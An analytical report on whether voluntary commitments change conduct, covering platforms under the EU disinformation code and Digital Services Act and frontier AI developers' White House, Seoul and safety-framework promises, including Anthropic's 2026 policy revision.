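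We can't judge directly from this evidence what the accord achieved, because the tools, the prompts and the political situation all changed between the two elections. But OpenAI tightened its safeguards against fake evidence of fraud when no accord was in force, so companies evidently have other reasons to act. Google and Meta weakened theirs between the spring and October of 2026, more than a year after the accord expired, so its expiry is a poor explanation for the change.

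### Election teams and "backsliding"

Some companies kept staff and systems for elections. EconoTimes reported that Meta's plan for the midterms, published in February 2026, included an Election Operations Center and labels for AI images that carried C2PA data. OpenAI caught Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated articles in real news outlets. The 2024 accord had never required this work, because the articles were text.

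But ISD found that platforms had moved some of their election work from professional fact-checkers and safety teams to automated systems and ordinary users, and that outside researchers had little or no access to the platforms' AI features. After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, reported on research that found a growing need for coordination between election officials, AI companies and civil society, although 27 companies had promised two years earlier to keep up such contact with civil society.

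On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, senior Democrats in Congress complained that technology companies were "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). They wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. They could fairly compare the companies' conduct with their conduct in 2024, but they couldn't accuse anyone of breaking the accord, because its promises had expired almost 22 months earlier.

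## What changed when the EU put law behind its disinformation code?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had all signed a European code on disinformation years before the 2024 elections accord. The code had no legal force when it began in 2018, but it has been backed by law since 1 July 2025. Most of the same companies took part before and after the change, so their conduct is some evidence of what legal backing adds to a voluntary commitment.

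### The code on its own

The European Commission, the EU's executive, called for a code in April 2018. Platforms and advertising associations wrote it, advised by a board drawn from the media, universities and civil society. The board found that the code had "no clear and meaningful commitments" and no way to measure progress or enforce it, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021). Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed it anyway on 16 October 2018. Microsoft joined in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020.

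The code covered verifiably false or misleading information that people spread to make money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. It excluded satire, honest mistakes and openly partisan commentary. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) lists 15 commitments in five areas: advertising revenue, political advertising, fake accounts, help for users, and support for researchers. (The Commission's *A strengthened EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* gives 21, so the Commission has evidently divided them in more than one way.) Each company chose which commitments to accept. Twitter declined two, one to help users judge doubtful news and the other to give prominence to reliable sources.

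The signatories reported on themselves once a year. Facebook said it had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019. But this was a worldwide total, so the Commission could learn little from it about Europe, and outsiders couldn't tell how many fake accounts Facebook had missed. Platforms also counted their action against ordinary misleading advertisements, such as those making unsupported commercial claims, as work on disinformation.

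The code probably changed how platforms handled political advertising. Before the European Parliament election of May 2019, the main platforms labelled political advertisements and opened searchable public archives of them for the first time in the EU. In the months before the vote, the Commission had monitored the platforms especially closely on advertising and fake accounts. The platforms made less progress on their promises to users and researchers, which the Commission had not singled out. However, those promises may have been harder to keep, and the election gave the platforms their own reasons to hurry.

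In 2020, the Commission's staff found that platforms applied the code unevenly across countries and had not agreed on what its main terms meant. The platforms had promised to work on a definition of "issue-based" advertising, which promotes a cause rather than a candidate, but only Facebook produced one. The signatories had also promised to choose an outside organisation to review their reports. They never did, and the staff called this a breach of the code. The only penalty available was expulsion by the other signatories.

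The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends money and runs its policies, reviewed the platforms' reports from the Covid-19 pandemic. Google said it had blocked or removed more than 82.5 million advertisements related to the virus in eight months. Twitter said it hadn't found a single paid tweet containing misinformation. The Commission couldn't tell whether Twitter had less misinformation in its advertising or had looked less hard, because the platforms gave it no access to the underlying data. The auditors concluded that the code had failed to hold the platforms accountable. National broadcasting regulators had already recommended backing the code with law.

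### The 2022 version

In May 2021, the European Commission published guidance on what it wanted, and on 16 June 2022, 34 signatories launched a much longer code. The Commission counts 44 commitments and 128 more specific measures in it. Large platforms promised to report every six months, with figures for individual countries.

The new indicators produced some useful information. One asks how many researchers applied for access to a platform's data and how many the platform turned down. The code's reports have been the only source of these numbers, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. (The organisation, which has an interest in the code's success, signed it in 2023.)

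More exact questions also made it easier to see what companies had left out. Nine academics reviewed the first reports, which Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter submitted in early 2023. They judged that 55 per cent of the answers to qualitative questions were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) also found only partial compliance.

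Twitter, by then under Elon Musk's ownership, left the code in May 2023, as the Daily Tribune (2025) reports.

### The link to the Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. The Act requires the largest online companies to manage the risks they create, though it doesn't ban disinformation. Following the code is one way to carry out this duty. Six steps connect the duty to the code.

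1. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections and public debate.
2. It must then take measures to reduce those risks.
3. Joining and keeping a code that the Commission has recognised may count as one of these measures. It does not prove that the company has obeyed the Act.
4. If the Commission invites a company to take part in a code and the company refuses without a proper explanation, the Commission may take the refusal into account when it decides whether the company has broken the Act.
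5. An independent auditor checks every year whether the company has kept the commitments it signed. After a negative finding, the company has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations.
6. If the Commission finds that the company has broken the Act, it can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €6 billion, but the company would pay it for breaking the Act, not the code. The European Commission's *Disinformation* (2022) reports that when the 2022 code came out, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton warned that platforms risked such fines if they both repeatedly broke the code and failed to reduce risks properly. A company that breaks a promise can still argue that it dealt with the risk another way. The text of the Act published by the Council of the EU also states that companies remain free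 to choose whether to join a code, which makes the arrangement a form of co-regulation.

The code's signatories asked for legal recognition in October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and a board of national regulators each approved the request on 13 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) describes the code as a future benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. Recognition took effect on 1 July 2025.

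### Fewer promises

Before the Commission approved the code, the platforms revised the lists of measures they had signed up to. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025, and Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 lists. The table adds up that organisation's figures for each company, so a measure that a company accepted for two services counts twice.

| Company | Services | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change | Fact-checking measures in 2025 |
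|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% | Dropped all |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | Kept some, provided that similar services did too |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% | Dropped all |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp | 292 | 253 | −13% | Facebook and Instagram kept nearly all, subject to review |

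The average service's commitments fell from about 77 measures to 53, or by 31 per cent. This understates the change, because many measures concern running the code itself, such as its website, task force and reporting rules. Without them, the average fell from 44.5 to 24.8, or by 44 per cent. Measures on fact-checking fell by 64 per cent and those on political advertising by 55 per cent. Every platform dropped a promise to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking data.

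Google said the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services, and that it offered users other ways to check facts. LinkedIn called the measures disproportionate to its level of risk. But in its August 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated election misinformation as likely and critical in severity, and had named outside fact-checkers as one of its safeguards.

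Google, Microsoft and TikTok also dropped every measure on political advertising, saying they didn't allow political advertisements. Google's ban was new. It had announced in November 2024 that it would stop taking these advertisements in the EU because of a separate EU law on them. Microsoft's explanation is less convincing, because it had banned political advertisements worldwide in April 2019 and still accepted the measures in 2022. A platform with a ban still has to decide what counts as political, and Democracy Reporting International had found political actors in Romania getting around TikTok's rules. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing figures on enforcement.

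Microsoft dropped nearly all of Bing's promises on manipulation, including one to work with other services on malicious deepfakes and another to report on its policies against manipulative AI content. Less than a year earlier, Microsoft had promised in the 2024 elections accord to act against deceptive AI content.

### What independent studies found

The best recent check on the platforms' reports comes from the fact-checkers the platforms had promised to support. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared reports from 2024 and early 2025 with a survey of 41 experts in 21 EU countries. Botan found the respondents through the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers. Botan had also worked on EDMO's broader review, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025).

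Botan examined three commitments: to cooperate with fact-checkers, to use their work, and to give them data. Microsoft's compliance was low on all three. Meta and Google complied partially with the first two but poorly with the third, and TikTok complied partially with all three. The respondents mostly rated their dealings with Meta and Google as "good" or "fair", those with Bing as "poor", and those with TikTok as "poor" or "very poor". None of the respondents had an agreement with LinkedIn.

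Many fact-checkers said they rarely learned what a platform did with their work. One complained that the only data on its impact came from the platforms' own reports, "and we can't verify that it is accurate". The ratings rest on small numbers. The survey covered 50 agreements, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram and only four with TikTok. Fact-checkers also have a financial stake in the answer, because many of them depend on money from the platforms.

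Botan's evidence covers the platforms' behaviour before July 2025, when the code gained legal effect. In September 2025, EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, published a review called *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*. It reports that TikTok still had a fact-checking programme and that LinkedIn relied on a single partner for the whole of Europe. LinkedIn had therefore given up its promises on fact-checking but still did some.

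The European Commission says the platforms have since published their first reports under the recognised code. These are still self-reports, and two months was too short a time for the September review to show whether legal backing had changed much.

### What the X fine was about

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three grounds for the fine. X sold blue check marks that misled users and exposed them to impersonation and other scams. Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and lacked information, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would deal with the check marks and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual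 Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The Commission did not fine X for leaving the disinformation code or for hosting false posts. Its investigation, begun two years earlier, also covered illegal content and X's measures against information manipulation, but the December decision did not settle those issues.

Even so, two of the three grounds resemble promises Twitter made in 2018, when it agreed to disclose political advertising and support researchers. Leaving the code in 2023 freed the company from its promises but did not exempt X from the Act, which began to impose similar duties on the largest platforms in late August of that year.

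The EU's fine against X was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). TikTok avoided a similar dispute by giving the Commission legally binding commitments on advertising transparency, MLex reported. TikTok can't withdraw these commitments at will, as it could its promises under the code.

### Did the law strengthen the code or shrink it?

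The law probably made companies promise less. They cut their commitments just as those commitments were about to gain legal weight. LinkedIn dropped several, citing "auditing challenges" among its reasons, and complained that auditors would struggle with vague terms like "media literacy". EFCSN, a fact-checkers' group, pointed out in its *Statement on platforms' reduced commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* that the platforms had accepted the same measures while they were voluntary.

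A US administration hostile to European rules on online content also took office in January 2025, the same month the law changed. On 7 January, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme. Google and Microsoft might have cut their promises that winter even if the code had stayed voluntary.

The evidence that the law made the code more effective comes mainly from Meta's conduct. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States but kept nearly all its fact-checking commitments in the EU. Botan argued in July 2026 that the Digital Services Act seemed to be the only thing stopping Meta from doing the same in Europe. The comparison is unusually good because it involves the same company and products under different laws. But Meta also faced different political pressure in each place, and it had warned that it would reconsider its European commitments. The Act's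 general duty to reduce risks may also have been enough by itself to keep fact-checking going, in which case the code added little.

Both readings can be true, since a company facing heavier penalties for broken promises can respond by keeping more of them or by making fewer. Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary video site, has made 100 promises and keeps 50. When a law takes effect, it withdraws 40 of the promises it wasn't keeping. It now keeps 50 of its 60 remaining promises, so its compliance has risen from 50 to 83 per cent, but it treats disinformation as it did before.

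Microsoft's withdrawal from its fact-checking promises seems to have been a small loss, because Botan's evidence suggests that it was doing little to keep them anyway. Google's was probably a greater loss, because it had partly kept its promises. Botan found that Google had systematically built fact-checks into its services and tested how they worked.

In principle, a platform that drops a measure still has to reduce the risk. Democracy Reporting International reads the Act as requiring the platform to show that its alternative works at least as well. If the Commission insists on this, fewer commitments may not mean weaker protection. Otherwise, the companies have used the change in the law to escape commitments they no longer wanted. The fine against X doesn't show whether the Commission will insist, because it concerned other duties.

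### The objection about lawful speech

False information is usually legal, so critics of the code worry that it lets officials restrict lawful speech without passing a law against it and defending that law in court. The European Commission points out that it did not endorse the 2022 code, but it had told the signatories what it expected of them, and Breton then talked about fines. Early in the pandemic, the Commission also asked platforms to give more prominence to authoritative sources. A platform under such pressure may suppress too much out of caution, because the harm falls mostly on the user whose post disappears from view. The Commission's own staff admitted in 2020 that the code required no complaints procedure for people whose posts a platform had wrongly demoted.

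The American government has taken up this objection, and PBS News' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* describes the fine as a risk to relations with Washington. Democracy Reporting International replies that fact-checkers have never had the power to delete posts or control recommendations, because the platforms make those decisions. Much of the code concerns advertising, fake accounts and data for researchers, which have little to do with opinions. The Digital Services Act has also filled part of the gap the Commission's staff identified, by requiring platforms to explain their restrictions on posts and hear complaints about them.

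This is a good answer to the claim that officials or fact-checkers are deleting posts. It is less convincing about pressure, because the freedom to decline a code is worth less if a regulator can hold the refusal against a company. But the companies' behaviour in 2025 suggests that the pressure was limited. Google and Microsoft openly abandoned all their promises on fact-checking. The Commission approved the code anyway, three weeks after the companies published their new lists.

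## Have frontier AI developers kept their safety promises?

Before the EU's disinformation code gained legal weight, platforms withdrew many of their promises under it. AI developers have also made promises about dangerous models, at first with almost no legal backing, and some developers have since withdrawn or softened theirs. The oldest large set is the eight promises the Biden administration obtained from 16 companies.

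### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model without its owner's safeguards. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and pictures, publish reports on their models, study the risks to society, and use AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

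The July text applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model released at the time. Read literally, it placed few obligations on a company that never built such a model. The September text applied to models more powerful than a company's own best existing model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

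The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did far better on some promises than on others.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
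|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The companies scored worst on their commitment to secure model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Across three indicators, the 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and 11 companies earned none. A company that sells a model has every reason to advertise what it can do, but a programme for catching disloyal employees costs money and attracts few customers.

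Companies scored highest on watermarks and similar labels, with an average of 92 per cent. That figure is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The indicator on trust and safety teams illustrates the scoring. The companies promised to "empower" these teams, which look for abuse of a company's products and stop it. Wang and colleagues awarded the point if a company's documents named such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had made the team's assessments part of launch preparations and let the team use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, failed.

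Suppose that Calder, the imaginary developer, has a team of 50 who can stop any launch, but has never published anything about them. Calder gets a zero, while a rival gets a one for publishing a page about its powerful safety team, even though its chief executive ignores the team's warnings. Something similar can happen with real companies. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

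A zero may therefore mean that a company broke its promise or only that it disclosed nothing, as with the lowest rating in the Brennan Center's study of the elections accord. Only the sixth commitment promised public reports, so only there was failing to disclose a breach, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something useful without compromising their defences.

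The scores also cannot measure the effect of the commitments, because Wang and colleagues had no record of what the companies would have done without them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better, in which case the difference would reflect which companies signed first. They recommend that companies making such promises report after six months on what they have done, partly to show whether anything changed.

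### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

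The companies also agreed to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by the Seoul meeting. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the start of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, and xAI published a draft.

A company could publish its document on time and still not fully keep its promise. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept theirs, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

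By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. Zhang and colleagues count these eight companies as having broken the promise.

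At least two of the eight companies still had no framework 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai) by 3 June 2026, when evidence collection ended. The index doesn't grade the other six companies.

The Seoul commitments probably did lead some companies to publish safety frameworks. More than half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dated from 2025, the year of the deadline. A forthcoming European law may also have hurried some companies, but the deadline is the simplest explanation for so many frameworks appearing in February. This is better evidence that commitments have an effect than the scores for the White House commitments, though it concerns only publication, not what a company does when a model reaches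 a threshold.

The institute's reviewers found that companies rarely put numbers on the thresholds in their safety frameworks, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. A company can then avoid breaking its promise by deciding that its model hasn't quite reached the threshold.

### Late documents from xAI and Google

xAI's draft of February 2025 covered only future models, and the company said it would publish a finished version within three months. It missed that date in May without a public explanation. In July it released a new flagship model, Grok 4, and the finished framework came out on 20 August.

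The revision was an improvement because xAI now had a policy for the models it was selling. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that the framework doesn't name anyone with the authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Google's delay was shorter, and whether it broke a promise depends on what counts as a public release. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish a report with each significant new public release. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most powerful model, available to the public in late March 2025 but published the first safety documentation about three weeks later, in mid-April. Google explained that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the report when the model was generally available.

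In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. Companies agreed in Seoul to be open about how they carry out their promises, but the text sets no date for reporting on an individual model, so Google had an arguable case. The critics said that a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and anyone could use the experimental version. If calling a model "experimental" suspends the duty to report, the company can decide when that duty begins.

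Though short, the three-week delay matters because Google gained very little from it. If a company with Google's resources puts off a report just to launch slightly earlier, it is hard to be confident that it would hold back a model when it had much more to gain from releasing it.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Under its first safety framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after applying safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower.

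OpenAI's April 2025 revision added an exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

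The exception has some logic. If one company already sells a model without safeguards that can help somebody make a weapon, a second company prevents less harm by adding safeguards to its own. OpenAI would also have to announce that it was using the exception, so outsiders would at least find out.

The critics worry that if every developer has such a clause, the first company to cut corners will release the others from their promises. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers made this complaint about all the developers, saying that none of them has to apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't. OpenAI would also be judging both its rival's safeguards and its own, at a time when it was losing customers to that rival.

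Anthropic adopted a similar exception before OpenAI did, in a footnote to its October 2024 policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Its original policy had allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 footnote required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

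### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic wrote in the original policy that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

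A year later, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, which few companies do. It had finished one round of tests three days late, for instance, and in other rounds it had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but the company also relaxed a deadline it had missed.

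Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force from May 2025, still began with a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

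| Subject | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A highly capable model whose safeguards aren't adequate | Don't train or deploy it | Delay it if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| Models that automate AI research | Threshold at a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job; Anthropic must then make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold at a model that can double the pace of AI progress; the strong safety case becomes a recommendation to the industry |
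| Security against theft by hostile states | Required for the most advanced models | Recommended to the industry |
| Public reporting | Key materials on tests and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that only staff use |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: test results were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

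Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director said that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm, which he called a "frog-boiling" effect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

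Williams and Freund were also unhappy with the revision at first but later accepted it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the footnote meant it had never quite promised to. They preferred an honest statement of this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. Still, they thought a pause would have been a credible signal that the company believed its own warnings. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway won't alarm people in the same way.

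The old policy also had the defect of giving Anthropic a reason to find that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring heavy burdens or even a pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

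The timing supports both sides. Anthropic can say that it changed a rule it could no longer apply reliably, and that it published a report on the model's sabotage risk before its policy required one. A critic can say that the company replaced the promise just before keeping it became burdensome. Anthropic itself wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Because the company rewrote the promise in time, it didn't break it, at least under its own policy.

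Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that it helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. A policy under which Anthropic might release a model without adequate safeguards because others are doing so seems hard to reconcile with a promise not to release such a model "at all". Anthropic could answer that each signatory sets its own thresholds and may change them, and nobody is responsible for settling that dispute.

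### When every promise depends on the others

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

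Conditional promises aren't necessarily empty. In the AI race model by Han and colleagues, developers could do best by being careful only when racing others that had agreed to be careful. But Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply, and outside the model, a developer that cheats doesn't slow down.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each of these offers depends on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms they can all verify. None offered to go first or specified what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Each company can therefore sincerely support a pause without ever having to begin one.

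### Promises that cost something

Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when its earlier policy called for them. In May 2025, it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

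Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop these systems. The claim is self-reported but plausible, because the policy described the safeguards before the model existed and the company then built them. This is probably the best example so far of a safety framework affecting a developer's conduct. Following the policy was manageable, though, since Anthropic says it could introduce the safeguards at "reasonable costs", and it released the model without a pause.

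On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on stealing the weights. The old wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change made Anthropic's promise easier to keep in the same month that it fell due. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, so they made little difference to the risk. It disclosed the change in the policy's public log, where anyone could check the argument.

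In spring 2026, Anthropic held back a valuable product, its Mythos model, from general release. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to selected technology firms, banks and security companies, so that they could strengthen their defences. Holding the model back must have cost Anthropic sales, at least for a time, and competitors were hurrying to build something similar.

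But no threshold in Anthropic's safety framework required this restraint. The 2025 version had listed cyber attacks only as a subject for further study, and version 3.0 had removed that listing. An update in April 2026 only made explicit that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it saw fit. The company seems to have restrained itself because it feared the consequences, or the blame for them. Selling early access to banks may also have been good business. Whatever the motives, the episode is evidence that a developer can give up something valuable without having promised to, so it should not count as an effect of the framework.

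Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. It objected to their use in autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans, and it kept these limits even though the Pentagon had enormous power over it.

Even so, a limit on use has little effect if the company can't see how customers use its product. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He added that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

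### The latest grades

The Future of Life Institute published its most recent ratings of AI companies in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents, test results, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). The institute averaged these grades for each area, then averaged the areas into an overall score. The table shows the scores beside those from the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

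| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Signed at Seoul? | Framework by June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
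| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

Anthropic's score of 2.66 is a C+, and no company scored higher. In the institute's existential safety category, which covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as humans, the highest grade was a D+. Most companies' overall scores fell, but part of the drop may come from the indicators on military work and serious incidents that the July edition added.

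The grades for frameworks also suggest that companies lose little by signing a promise and ignoring it. Z.ai promised a framework and never published one, and it got the same D− as Alibaba Cloud, which had promised nothing. Mistral, another signatory, got the same F as DeepSeek, which had not signed. The reviewers even gave companies without frameworks a little credit for having signed relevant commitments.

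These ratings cover much more than whether companies keep their promises. A company gains credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and for answering the institute's own survey. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so a company that disagrees with it about policy may score worse than its conduct deserves. The outside reviewers partly protect against this, but they also choose how much weight to give each indicator.

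Openness can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and its staff had used the model widely before the outside tests finished. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but it is unclear whether letting thousands of employees use one counts as deployment. The reviewers reasonably criticised the gap. Other companies may have the same gap but have not disclosed it.

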